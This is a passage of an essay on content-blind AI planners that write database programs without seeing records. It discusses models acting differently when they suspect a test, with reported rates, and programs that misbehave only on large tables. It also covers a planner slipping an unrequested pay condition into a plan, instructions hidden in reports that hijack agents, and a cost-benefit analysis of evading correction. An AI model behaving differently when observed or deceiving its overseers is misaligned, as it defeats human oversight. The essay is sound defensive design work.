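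The hospital can at least make any loosening of the restriction visible. Before each update of the agent, software can run the swapping test on two invented databases with the same schema and block the update if the planner's input differs between the two. A manager can still remove the test, but that would be a deliberate decision, and there would be a record of it.

### The same view in tests and in use

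Hiding the data may also make safety tests more reliable. An agent may behave well when it suspects a test and badly otherwise. A content-blind planner doesn't see the clues in test data that could make an agent suspicious, such as patients called "Test Patient" or an implausible number of patients born on 1 January.

Let $P(a \mid v)$ be the probability that the planner writes plan $a$ when its view is $v$. If an invented database and the real one give the same view for a question $q$, then

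$$P(a \mid D_{\text{test}}, q) = P(a \mid v) = P(a \mid D_{\text{real}}, q).$$

Whatever its aims, the planner can't write good plans for invented patients and bad plans for real ones, because it can't tell from its inputs which patients are real. This matters because models suspect tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model.

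The equation covers the plan but not its effects. A planner could write a program that misbehaves only when the table has more than 10,000 rows, which would never happen with a small test database. However, the planner writes that condition just as often in tests as in real use, so testers can find it by reading the programs, though they may miss it if they look only at the results.

For an agent to see the same thing in a test as in real use, the requests must match too, and test requests are often tidier than real ones or hint at what the tester wants to know. A single sentence may be enough to change the agent's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. When Claude Fable 5.2 was told that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of attempts in which it took a forbidden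 shortcut fell from 34% to 7%.

Agents can also do worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found this in all six models it compared. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate a lot. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the rate in opposite directions. A planner that can't see the data can still guess a test's purpose from the wording of the request.

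The best remedy is to test with real requests. OpenAI does something similar with Deployment Simulation, which takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply and has a new model write another. A hospital could remove any names doctors had typed in last month's questions, then replay the questions to a new planner that has the real schema but no patient records.

A planner can also recognize a test from the schema if the tables belong to a famous benchmark or one of them is called `patients_staging`. If tests always run at three in the morning, or in bursts of 500, a planner that receives the time or a record of earlier requests can distinguish them from real use, such as a doctor's question at noon.

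The argument still fails if differentially private noise is added to the results. The guarantee applies to databases that differ in one person's record, but an invented database differs from the real one in everybody's. When $k$ records change, the probability of a result can change by a factor of up to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With 1,000 patients and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this is $e^{500}$, which is too large to be a useful limit. The planner may well be able to tell from the noisy counts which database is real.

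Even with identical views, a test covers only the requests in it. If a planner writes a bad plan with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. After 1,000 clean tests on a fair sample of real requests, the hospital can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about 0.3%. At 1,000 requests a day, that could still mean up to about three bad plans a day. A planner that misbehaves only on one very rare request would almost certainly pass.

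### Earlier proposals to withhold knowledge

Several AI safety researchers have proposed keeping knowledge from an AI system, though usually not knowledge of particular records. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) urge more work on systems that don't model human preferences or thinking. They imagine an AI that designs a city's public transport. If it has a good model of what people approve of, reviewers' approval is no longer an independent check and is weaker evidence that the design is good, because the system may have found one that only looks good. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

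They also expect bugs to do more damage in a system that models people. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an objective about solving puzzles, the system fails at puzzles. If the objective is human wellbeing, the same mistake could make the system pursue what people least want. A system that understands human psychology could also manipulate its overseers more easily.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that AI systems without human models would be hard to use. People specify most tasks by saying what they want, and even an abstract puzzle contains clues about whoever wrote it. Another objection is that supervising a system's reasoning inevitably teaches it something about people, so avoiding human models may mean giving up some of the supervision that would make it safe.

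Hiding the data from a language model doesn't make its description of a program independent of what the reader wants to hear. A model that plans a payroll program without seeing the salaries can still predict what a manager would like to read about it, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing. A reviewer should therefore check the program itself and give little weight to the model's description.

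Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, discusses a stricter version called STEM AI, which would work only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics and would not model people at all. It could still be very valuable, for instance by helping to cure major diseases. But Hubinger points out that it couldn't help make other AI systems safe, since its safety comes from never thinking about people. It might then speed up the development of dangerous systems without matching progress in controlling them. A content-blind planner keeps its general knowledge of people and loses only the particulars, so it gives up much less than STEM AI but also gains much less protection against manipulation.

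Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes hiding part of the agent's own goal. The agent can get a score for any situation it considers, but can't examine the function that produces the score. It also loses points for learning about that function. If $u'(s)$ is the hidden score of situation $s$, and $k$ measures what the agent knows about the hidden function, its full score is

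$$u = u'(s) - k(u'(s)).$$

When the agent does something its designers dislike, they correct it, and it learns something about its goal from the correction. It also loses points, so it tries to work out what its designers want and do that. Garcia argues that this works whatever the hidden function is, and works better as the agent gets more intelligent.

The argument depends on how likely the designers are to step in. Suppose misbehaviour gains the agent $g$ points, correction costs it $c$, and the chance of correction is $p$. The agent expects to come out ahead if

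$$g - pc > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < \frac{g}{c}.$$

With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, the agent benefits on average from misbehaving whenever the chance of correction is below 10%. Garcia argues that designers can deter this by raising the penalty, as long as the agent isn't certain of deceiving them. But they have to set the penalty before they know how good at deception the agent will become, and a more intelligent agent can probably lower the chance of correction. Garcia acknowledges that the agent might also try to change what its designers want. The paper has no experiments and leaves open whether the method could work for language models.

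*Role Architectures* (Drexler, 2023) comes closest to the design of a content-blind agent. It suggests giving models narrow roles, such as proposing a plan or criticising one, each with specified inputs and actions. Each task starts afresh, people choose among the proposals, and the plan goes ahead in small steps so that one mistake does limited damage. In this scheme, a payroll planner would receive the schema but not the salaries, because its role doesn't require them.

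Good behaviour is easier to define when the planner needs to be safe in only one job, but this depends on keeping the roles narrow. Drexler notes that long-term memory can undo the fresh start, and suggests storing it in a form that people can inspect. A reader commented on the article that some people will deliberately build malicious agents from openly available models. Neither narrow roles nor hiding the data can prevent that.

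### What an agent knows and what it aims at

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists three properties of an agent: intelligence (which includes acquiring and using knowledge), the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate probabilities instead of choosing actions, with training designed to keep goals from emerging. A content-blind design limits part of what the planner knows, and the executor can limit what the planner does, but neither changes the planner's goals.

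Suppose two planners receive the manager's request and the same schema. One tries to carry out the request, but the other learned in training to keep costs down and adds `AND sick_days < 5` to the condition for the rise. Hiding more rows from the second planner wouldn't help, because it hasn't seen any. A checker could catch the extra condition, since the manager never mentioned sick days.

Good aims don't make the agent safe either. A planner whose goal really was to protect children would still send the Year 9 report to the accused teacher, because it couldn't see that he was the accused.

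### A local model or a person instead

An organisation that worries about exposing its data to an outside model company could run a model on its own servers and let it read everything. It could do the same on secure hardware in a rented data centre, if it trusts the hardware. Having a person approve each plan addresses a different problem, which is that the agent may plan something harmful.

| Problem | Content-blind planner | Sighted local model | Person who approves each plan |
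|---|---|---|---|
| An outside company receives patient records | Prevented, apart from what users type | Prevented | Not affected |
| One ward enters milligrams | Caught if the program checks for it | Often caught, if the model reads those rows | Missed, unless the person also looks at the data |
| A plan cuts the pay of sick employees | Possible | Possible | Caught by a careful reader |
| A report goes to the teacher it accuses | Missed if only the text names him | Caught if the model reads and understands the report | Missed, unless the person reads the report |
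| A report contains instructions for the agent | Can't change the plan | Can change the plan | Caught if the person notices the change |

A local model keeps the data away from an outside provider and can use its judgement on the content. But because it reads the data, it can also repeat it to the wrong user, follow instructions hidden in a report, and spot the signs of a test database. The organisation can keep some of the benefit of hiding the data by having a planner that can't see it write the program, and a local model read the rows that the program selects. If the local model can only flag a strange dose to the doctor, hostile text in those rows can cause a false alarm or hide a real problem, but it can't change what the program does.

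Human approval is the only one of these measures that uses knowledge of the purpose, but it is slow. At two minutes each, 200 plans take a person six hours and forty minutes, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. That rules it out for most of the hospital's queries. A pay rise happens perhaps once a year and affects everyone in the grade, so the manager can spare ten minutes to read the plan and the new wage bill. A school that receives two reports of abuse a week doesn't need an agent to sort them. A trained person should read both, and the software can make sure neither gets lost.
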